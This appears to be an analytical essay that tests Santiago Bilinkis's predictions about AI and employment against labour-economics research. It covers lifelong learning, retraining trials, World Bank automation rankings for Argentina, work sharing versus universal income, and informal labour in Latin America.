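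Empathy may keep people employed without earning them good pay. Childcare and elder care require a great deal of empathy, but England, Budig and Folbre (2002) found in *Wages of Virtue* that care work in the United States generally paid less than other jobs with similar requirements. Empathy also takes up only part of most professionals' time, so a hospital that wants humans to deliver bad news could employ fewer doctors or give the task to nurses.

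### A fifth of our time

Bilinkis argues that people now spend 100% of their time learning for 20% of their lives, and should instead spend 20% of their time learning for 100% of their lives. The two plans contain the same amount of learning:

100% × 20% of a life = 20% × 100% of a life

Over 80 years, both come to 16 years of study, spaced differently. The case for spreading it out is that knowledge goes out of date, and that people know better at 45 than at 18 what they need to learn. The case against is that later learning depends on earlier learning, and that a skill acquired at 20 can be used for more working years than one acquired at 60. Nobody would want six-year-olds to learn to read one day a week, so in practice the formula means adding adult study to childhood schooling, which raises the total.

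Bilinkis says that people aged 15 to 19 spend almost 1,200 hours a year learning, while people aged 35 to 54 spend only 23. If the older group spent a fifth of an 1,800-hour work year learning, that would be 360 hours, about 16 times as much as now. This equals one working day a week, or nine full working weeks a year.

His listeners didn't feel much need for this advice. In his radio poll, 70% said AI wouldn't transform their jobs, and 70% said they were ready for the changes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% gave both answers, and they may have felt ready because they didn't expect much to change. By November 2023, according to La Nación, he was saying that 90% of people felt unprepared. Neither figure comes from a proper sample, but it is believable that fewer people felt ready after ChatGPT came out.

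The 360 hours must come from either paid working time or workers' own time. If employers provide them, they lose a fifth of the working time they pay for, and they have little reason to teach general skills that a worker can take to a competitor. For people in informal employment, no employer is likely to pay. Workers who train in their own time need about seven hours every week on top of their jobs. Bilinkis has recommended that companies encourage training, but in 2019 he also told people to take charge of their own through online courses, as El Cronista reported. Such courses are cheap, but *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that only about 3% of participants completed those that Harvard and MIT offered on their platform in 2017–18. Bilinkis came closer to the real problem in Universidad ORT Uruguay's *The limits that used to come from outside* (2022), where he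 said that institutions and education must adapt to the faster pace of change.

### What retraining has achieved

Trials in Latin America have had mixed results. *Subsidizing Vocational Training for Disadvantaged Youth in Colombia* (Attanasio, Kugler and Meghir, 2011) examines a programme that gave poor young people three months of classes and three months in a company. Women randomly assigned a place earned nearly 20% more than women who weren't, while men gained little at first. A follow-up found that participants still did better in formal employment up to ten years later.

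*Long-Run Effects of Youth Training Programs* (Alzúa, Cruces and López, 2016) followed low-income young people in Córdoba, Argentina, who had entered a public lottery for vocational training and an internship. After 18 months the winners were 8 percentage points more likely to have a formal job, but by 33 months the gain had largely disappeared. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviewed programmes across developing countries and found that vocational training typically got about two more people in every hundred into work.

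Some American programmes have done much better. Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, found lasting earnings gains of more than 10% from courses that screen applicants and prepare them for particular industries with vacancies. The training with the best record prepares people for jobs that employers are already trying to fill. This is awkward for Bilinkis, who recommends transferable abilities because, he says, nobody knows which jobs are coming. Most participants in all these trials were young or poorly paid, so the results are only a rough guide to how a 50-year-old accountant would fare.

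Creativity, one of the transferable abilities he recommends, has also become a less safe choice. In the early talk he predicted that within ten years employers would look above all for innovation, creativity and continuous learning, and he said society needed rule-breakers. By 2023 he thought AI's great power was creating things.

### AI instead of English

In *¿Qué vale la pena aprender?*, a podcast episode based on a survey of students, teachers and parents, Bilinkis (2023) asked what schools should drop to make room for new subjects. His own answer, given to Occhiato, was to study AI rather than English.

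That answer is hard to reconcile with his own fear that people will lose thinking skills, because learning a foreign language exercises most of the abilities that he and Sigman want people to keep practising. AI skills also go out of date quickly. In 2023 he and Sigman expected writing good prompts to become a fundamental skill, but by June 2026 he was saying that merely asking a chatbot questions no longer made sense. Someone who had spent those three years learning English would still be able to use it. His advice makes more sense for an adult who needs to keep a job next year than for a ten-year-old.

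According to Marin (2026), in *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford*, the economist Daniel Susskind wants schools to teach the use of AI while also strengthening reading, mathematics and critical thinking from the earliest years. He warns that pupils who aren't taught with AI will fall behind. An experiment in Turkey supports doing both, with some care over how pupils use AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, let secondary school pupils practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. These pupils solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without a chatbot, but scored 17% worse than them in a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

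### Planning for a world he cannot picture

Bilinkis also advises people to practise thinking about the future, arguing that the faster something moves, the further ahead one needs to see. In the early talk he scolded his audience for not changing their career plans or talking to their children about studying something else. By October 2026 he couldn't imagine the world two years ahead. A university degree in Argentina commonly takes five years or more, so by his account a student starting now can't choose one by predicting the job at the end of it.

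A driver who can't see further ahead when the car speeds up needs to be able to stop sooner. For a worker, that could mean keeping some savings, choosing short courses over long ones and not tying a career to a single employer or program. His 2023 call for "plasticity", the ability to change as fast as the times demand, fits this approach better than his advice to look further ahead. So does the 20% formula, because someone who studies a little every year can change direction without having predicted anything.

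## What the change could mean for Argentina and Latin America

Bilinkis opened his talk, given in late 2017 or later, with what he called the good news that Argentina led the world, then explained that it led in the percentage of jobs that robots were going to replace. La Nación gives no source for the claim, which probably comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*. That report estimated how much employment computers could take over in 41 economies. According to El Cronista's *Brecha digital y empleos*, the Bank had presented it in Buenos Aires with the cabinet chief and two ministers present, so the figures were well known there.

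### The ranking behind the claim

The Bank started from 2013 estimates by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the probability that computers could do each of 702 American occupations. The Bank then weighted each probability by the number of people in that occupation in each country. If half of a country's workers had jobs with a probability of 90% and the other half had jobs with a probability of 40%, the country's score would be 65%, about the same as Argentina's.

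That score put Argentina 24th of the 41. Ethiopia came first with 85%, and China had 77%. But the Bank also published a second figure, which allowed for the slower spread of technology in poorer countries. Nahirñak and O'Connor, in *La tendencia de automatización del trabajo en Argentina*, give both figures for eleven Latin American countries, including these six:

| Country | Technically possible | After adjustment for slow adoption | Second figure ÷ first |
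|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 64.6% | 64.6% | 1.00 |
| Uruguay | 63.1% | 63.1% | 1.00 |
| Ecuador | 68.6% | 49.4% | 0.72 |
| Costa Rica | 68.4% | 49.2% | 0.72 |
| Guatemala | 75.3% | 46.5% | 0.62 |
| Bolivia | 66.8% | 41.3% | 0.62 |

The last column suggests that the Bank applied the same discount to all countries in an income group. Argentina got no discount, apparently because the World Bank (2015) had just moved it up to the high-income group. The other high-income economies in the chart all had lower unadjusted scores, and a ratio of 0.72 would bring China down to about 55%. So Argentina very probably ranked first in the world on the adjusted measure, and Bilinkis seems to have been quoting a real ranking.

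However, Argentina ranked first because its income category had changed. A year later, the World Bank (2016) left the country unclassified while it waited for revised national accounts, and Argentina has been in the upper-middle-income group for most years since. With that group's discount, its score would have been about 46%, behind Uruguay, Ecuador, Costa Rica and Panama.

The consultancy McKinsey's estimates don't put Argentina first either. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* compares them with the Bank's figures for nine countries, and McKinsey's 48% for Argentina is the third lowest. The two sets of estimates share only about 12% of their variance, so they barely agree on which countries are more exposed.

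Bilinkis also changed the statistic's "could" to "will". The Bank wrote that most developing countries should not worry about large net job losses from automation in the short term. The statistic also gives little support to his warning to the professions. Frey and Osborne gave lawyers a 3.5% probability of automation, doctors less than 1% and reporters 11%. Argentina's high score came largely from jobs in shops, offices and factories.

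### Why cheap labour slows machines down

A firm that could replace a worker with a machine will do so only if the machine costs less. For example, a hypothetical packing machine that does the work of one packer costs $24,000, lasts four years and needs $2,000 of maintenance a year, for a total of $8,000 a year.

- A firm that pays its packer $30,000 a year saves $22,000 a year by buying the machine.
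- A firm that pays $9,000 saves only $1,000. If it has to borrow the money at 10%, it pays about $1,200 a year in interest (on an average debt of $12,000) and loses by the purchase.
- A workshop that pays $5,000 off the books has no reason to look at the catalogue.

Estimates of technical feasibility don't account for all this. Nahirñak and O'Connor's list of the most automatable work in Argentina includes street vending. Vending machines have existed for more than a century, but people still sell drinks on the street in Buenos Aires because their labour is cheap and they can walk to where the customers are.

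Firms must also be able to use the technology. The World Bank found that only about a third of urban jobs in a sample of developing countries involved any digital technology. During Mauricio Macri's presidency (2015–2019), the Council on Foreign Relations noted that strong unions and unreliable electricity slowed automation in Argentina, while an ageing population and years of low investment gave companies reasons to buy robots.

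Generative AI weakens the first of these brakes. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, far less than even a very low wage, and the firm doesn't have to buy a machine. Firms still have to reorganise the work, and poor connections and a lack of skills still hold them back. Argentina doesn't do well on these. In June 2024 it ranked ahead of only three Latin American countries in the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *IMF ranking issues artificial intelligence warning for Argentina's economy* (2024). McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of Latin America's working hours, mostly through AI agents, but expects the region to adopt it later than rich countries.

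### Jobs at risk, jobs that could gain and jobs held back

The most useful regional estimates separate jobs that AI could take from jobs it could improve. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, did this for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* summarises the results:

- Generative AI could affect 26–38% of the region's jobs in some way.
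- It could fully automate 2–5% of jobs.
- It could make workers more productive in 8–14% of jobs, mostly formal, urban ones held by educated people.
- Poor digital access holds back up to half of the jobs that could gain, about 17 million.

Up to 7% of all jobs could miss out on AI's benefits for lack of a decent internet connection, which is more than the 2–5% the study puts at risk of full automation. The 2–5% estimate may now be too low, because the study predates capable AI agents. A large group of other affected jobs falls into neither category. AI might take over some tasks in those jobs and help with others, and nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger.

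A newer ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries suggests that poor internet access often doesn't protect the jobs at risk. According to eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade, the study found that workers in jobs vulnerable to automation are often online already, even in poor countries. A clerk who types invoices, for example, already uses a computer. Developing countries may therefore suffer the disruption before they see much of the gain in productivity.

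Research by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) also points to a divide between formal and informal workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the region's divided labour market, cites an IDB study that projects gains mainly in sales, architecture, education, health and personal services, where formal workers are overrepresented. Informal firms are usually small and short of credit, so their workers are less likely to be displaced, but also less likely to become more productive. CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, made a related correction to the Frey and Osborne method by excluding low-productivity sectors from the risk calculation.

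Automation could still affect informal workers. Where unemployment insurance is limited, a clerk who loses a formal job can't afford to search for long and may start driving for an app or selling food. That adds competition for people who already do this work, so their earnings might fall even if unemployment hardly rises.

### Who is exposed in Argentina

The Argentine government's *Impacto de la inteligencia artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado* estimates that 54% of formal private-sector jobs, or 3.01 million, are in occupations where generative AI could do at least half of the tasks. That share is more than ten times the regional estimate for full automation, but it includes jobs that AI could do only in part. The estimate leaves out public employees and informal workers, who together outnumber formal private employees.

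The skill levels most exposed to automation depend on the technology. Using household survey data from 2016 and the older probabilities, Nahirñak and O'Connor found an average automation probability of 62% across the economy, with 84% in office administration, 78% in commerce, 42% in health and 24% in teaching. Commerce employed 1.9 million people. On farms, unskilled workers were among the most exposed and professionals among the least, while in administration workers at every level of qualification were highly exposed. Bonavida Foschiatti (2020), in *El riesgo de automatización en Argentina*, measured how routine each occupation's tasks are and found that some low-skilled occupations are not very exposed. House cleaning, for example, requires little schooling but isn't routine, because cleaners have to adapt to what they find on the floor.

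Generative AI shifts exposure towards workers with more education, who write, calculate and advise. It also affects more of Argentina's workers than it would have a generation ago, because work there and in Uruguay has moved from manual to cognitive tasks over about 20 years, according to the World Bank.

New jobs may appear far from the old ones. Cafferata (2026) compared 18 economies and found that those where services make up a larger share of the economy are more exposed to AI. The correlation is strong, but he does not treat it as causal. In Argentina, he expects jobs to grow mainly in construction, logistics and local suppliers around large physical investments, more than in the extractive industries themselves. Much of that investment is in places such as the Vaca Muerta shale fields in Patagonia, about 1,000 kilometres from the offices of Buenos Aires.

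### Sharing the work instead of the money

Bilinkis has changed his view, or at least his emphasis, on what to do if work runs short. In October 2015 he told the annual conference of IDEA, an Argentine business association, that a basic income might be a solution to mass technological unemployment. BIEN, an international network that follows the debate on basic income, records in *Santiago Bilinkis, at The Future of Employment IDEA Annual Conference* that he also spoke about John Maynard Keynes's hope that machines would do most human work in a far more equal society. In the later talk he still said that Silicon Valley and the rich world were seriously debating universal income, but he offered an alternative. If society can produce the same wealth with half the work, he said, it can share out the work instead of the money, giving people more time for relationships and hobbies.

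He supported this with one of his radio polls, in which he asked listeners whether they could be happy with a universal allowance and no possibility of ever working again. A large majority said no. But a universal income doesn't stop anyone from working, and the poll had no option for listeners who would have liked both the allowance and a job. The answers suggest that people value work, which is a point in favour of sharing it, but they are weak evidence of whether people would want a universal income.

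To illustrate his proposal, suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week at $10 an hour. Together they work 4,000 hours a week, earning $400 each and costing their employer $40,000. New software then halves the hours needed to 2,000.

| | People with work | Hours each | Hourly pay | Weekly pay each | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | $10 | $400 | $40,000 |
| Layoffs | 50 | 40 | $10 | $400 | $20,000 |
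| Shared work, same hourly pay | 100 | 20 | $10 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Shared work, same weekly pay | 100 | 20 | $20 | $400 | $40,000 |

If hourly pay stays the same, sharing the work halves everyone's income. To keep incomes intact, the employer must double hourly pay, which uses up the whole $20,000 that the software saved. A universal income would have to come from the same $20,000. If the firm laid off 50 people and the state taxed away the full saving, it could pay all 100 people $200 a week. The 50 with jobs would then have $600 and the others $200. Work sharing treats these 100 people more equally, but it gives nothing to anyone outside the firm.

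The employer has little reason to agree to either. A firm that kept its old wage bill would lose customers to a rival that laid off half its staff and could then cut its prices. If every firm cuts prices, the $20,000 goes to customers and none is left to double hourly pay. Work sharing on this scale would therefore need a law or an industry-wide agreement, and even that wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

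Smaller cuts in hours have not created many jobs. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) found that when West German industries shortened the working week, hourly pay rose enough to protect workers' earnings, but employment didn't grow. Chile cut its legal week from 48 to 45 hours in 2005, and *Do Reductions of Standard Hours Affect Employment Transitions?* (Sánchez, 2013) found higher hourly pay and no clear effect on employment. Neither cut followed a sudden halving of the work to be done, so these are imperfect tests of Bilinkis's idea. They suggest that workers can keep their pay when hours fall modestly, and that employers don't automatically hire others to make up the lost hours.

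Hours are also hard to move between occupations. If AI halves the work of accounts clerks but doesn't reduce the work of nurses, the clerks can share their remaining work but can't take over the nurses' shifts.

"The same wealth" is also an odd target for Argentina, where about three in ten people were below the official poverty line in 2025. If productivity doubled, many Argentines would presumably rather have more income than more free time, and around a tenth of the workforce already works fewer hours than it wants. When Congress was considering two bills to shorten the working week, Santiago Bulat, an economist at IDEA, granted that hours are falling worldwide and that the bills were well intentioned, but argued that the change wouldn't work in Argentina, according to El Cronista's *Reducción de la jornada laboral*. Bilinkis's proposal is easier to defend than an immediate cut, because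 he starts from a productivity gain that would pay for the shorter hours. But Argentina has not had that gain, and its income per person was lower in 2024 than in 2011.

### People without an employer

More than four in ten Argentine workers have informal jobs, and across Latin America the share is about half. A shorter legal week does not help a street vendor, who has no employer to raise her hourly pay. It might even increase informal employment if small firms respond to higher labour costs by hiring off the books.

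Universal income suits such a labour market better because it doesn't depend on having an employer. Since 2009 Argentina has paid a child allowance to parents who are unemployed or work informally. In 2020, during the pandemic, it offered an emergency payment of 10,000 pesos, which it made three times. It expected about 3.6 million claims but ended up paying nearly 9 million people. The state could evidently get money to people outside formal employment, though it had badly underestimated how many there were.

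A permanent payment would be expensive. Giving everyone a tenth of the average income per person costs a tenth of GDP in any country. Argentina collects a little under 30% of GDP in taxes, so even this small payment would take about a third of its revenue, unless it replaced existing benefits. The Latin American average is closer to a fifth of GDP, so the same payment would take about half of revenue. Taxing formal wages more heavily to pay for it would give firms another reason to hire informally.

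Employers pay for work sharing directly, so a government with weak finances needn't raise the money first. Work sharing also reaches the workers most exposed to generative AI, who mostly have formal jobs, while universal income would reach the people with the least protection. A government could combine the two, for instance with shorter hours in formal firms and a larger child allowance for everyone else, but Bilinkis doesn't seem to have proposed this.

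### How Argentine economists see it

Bilinkis has said little about policy for Argentina or the region. He calls for changes in education and, since 2026, for regulation of AI, but he hasn't set out who would pay for a universal income or how shorter hours would work for people without contracts. Several Argentine economists have examined these questions in more detail.

Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Darío Judzik, of the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, have the views closest to Bilinkis's. In *Automatizados* (2025), they take seriously the possibility of a future with much less paid work and treat income distribution as a central problem. Bilinkis only touches on that problem at the end of his talk.

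CIPPEC, a Buenos Aires think tank, argues that Argentina could suffer more from adopting too little technology than from adopting too much, which is nearly the opposite of the warning in "Argentina leads". Rapetti and Albrieu (2018), in *Robots en las pampas*, argue that the usual account, in which new work eventually makes up for lost jobs, doesn't fit Argentina's past. When disruptive technologies appeared, some countries pulled far ahead in income and productivity while others fell behind. Albrieu (2021), in *A la revolución hay que hacerla*, wants innovation that is inclusive by design, with changes in macroeconomic policy, education and labour rules. CIPPEC's argument is persuasive for the country as a whole, but a 50-year-old clerk can still lose a job even if adoption makes Argentina richer.

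Cecilia Rikap, an Argentine economist at University College London, argues in *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) that a few large companies turn knowledge that many others helped to produce into assets that only they control, and then charge everyone else for access. This is a serious problem for both of Bilinkis's remedies, because the leading AI models that Argentine firms rent come from abroad. If a foreign supplier charged the employer in the example above $15,000 a week for the software, only $5,000 of the saving would remain in Argentina to share. The 100 people on 20 hours could then earn at most $250 a week each instead of $400.
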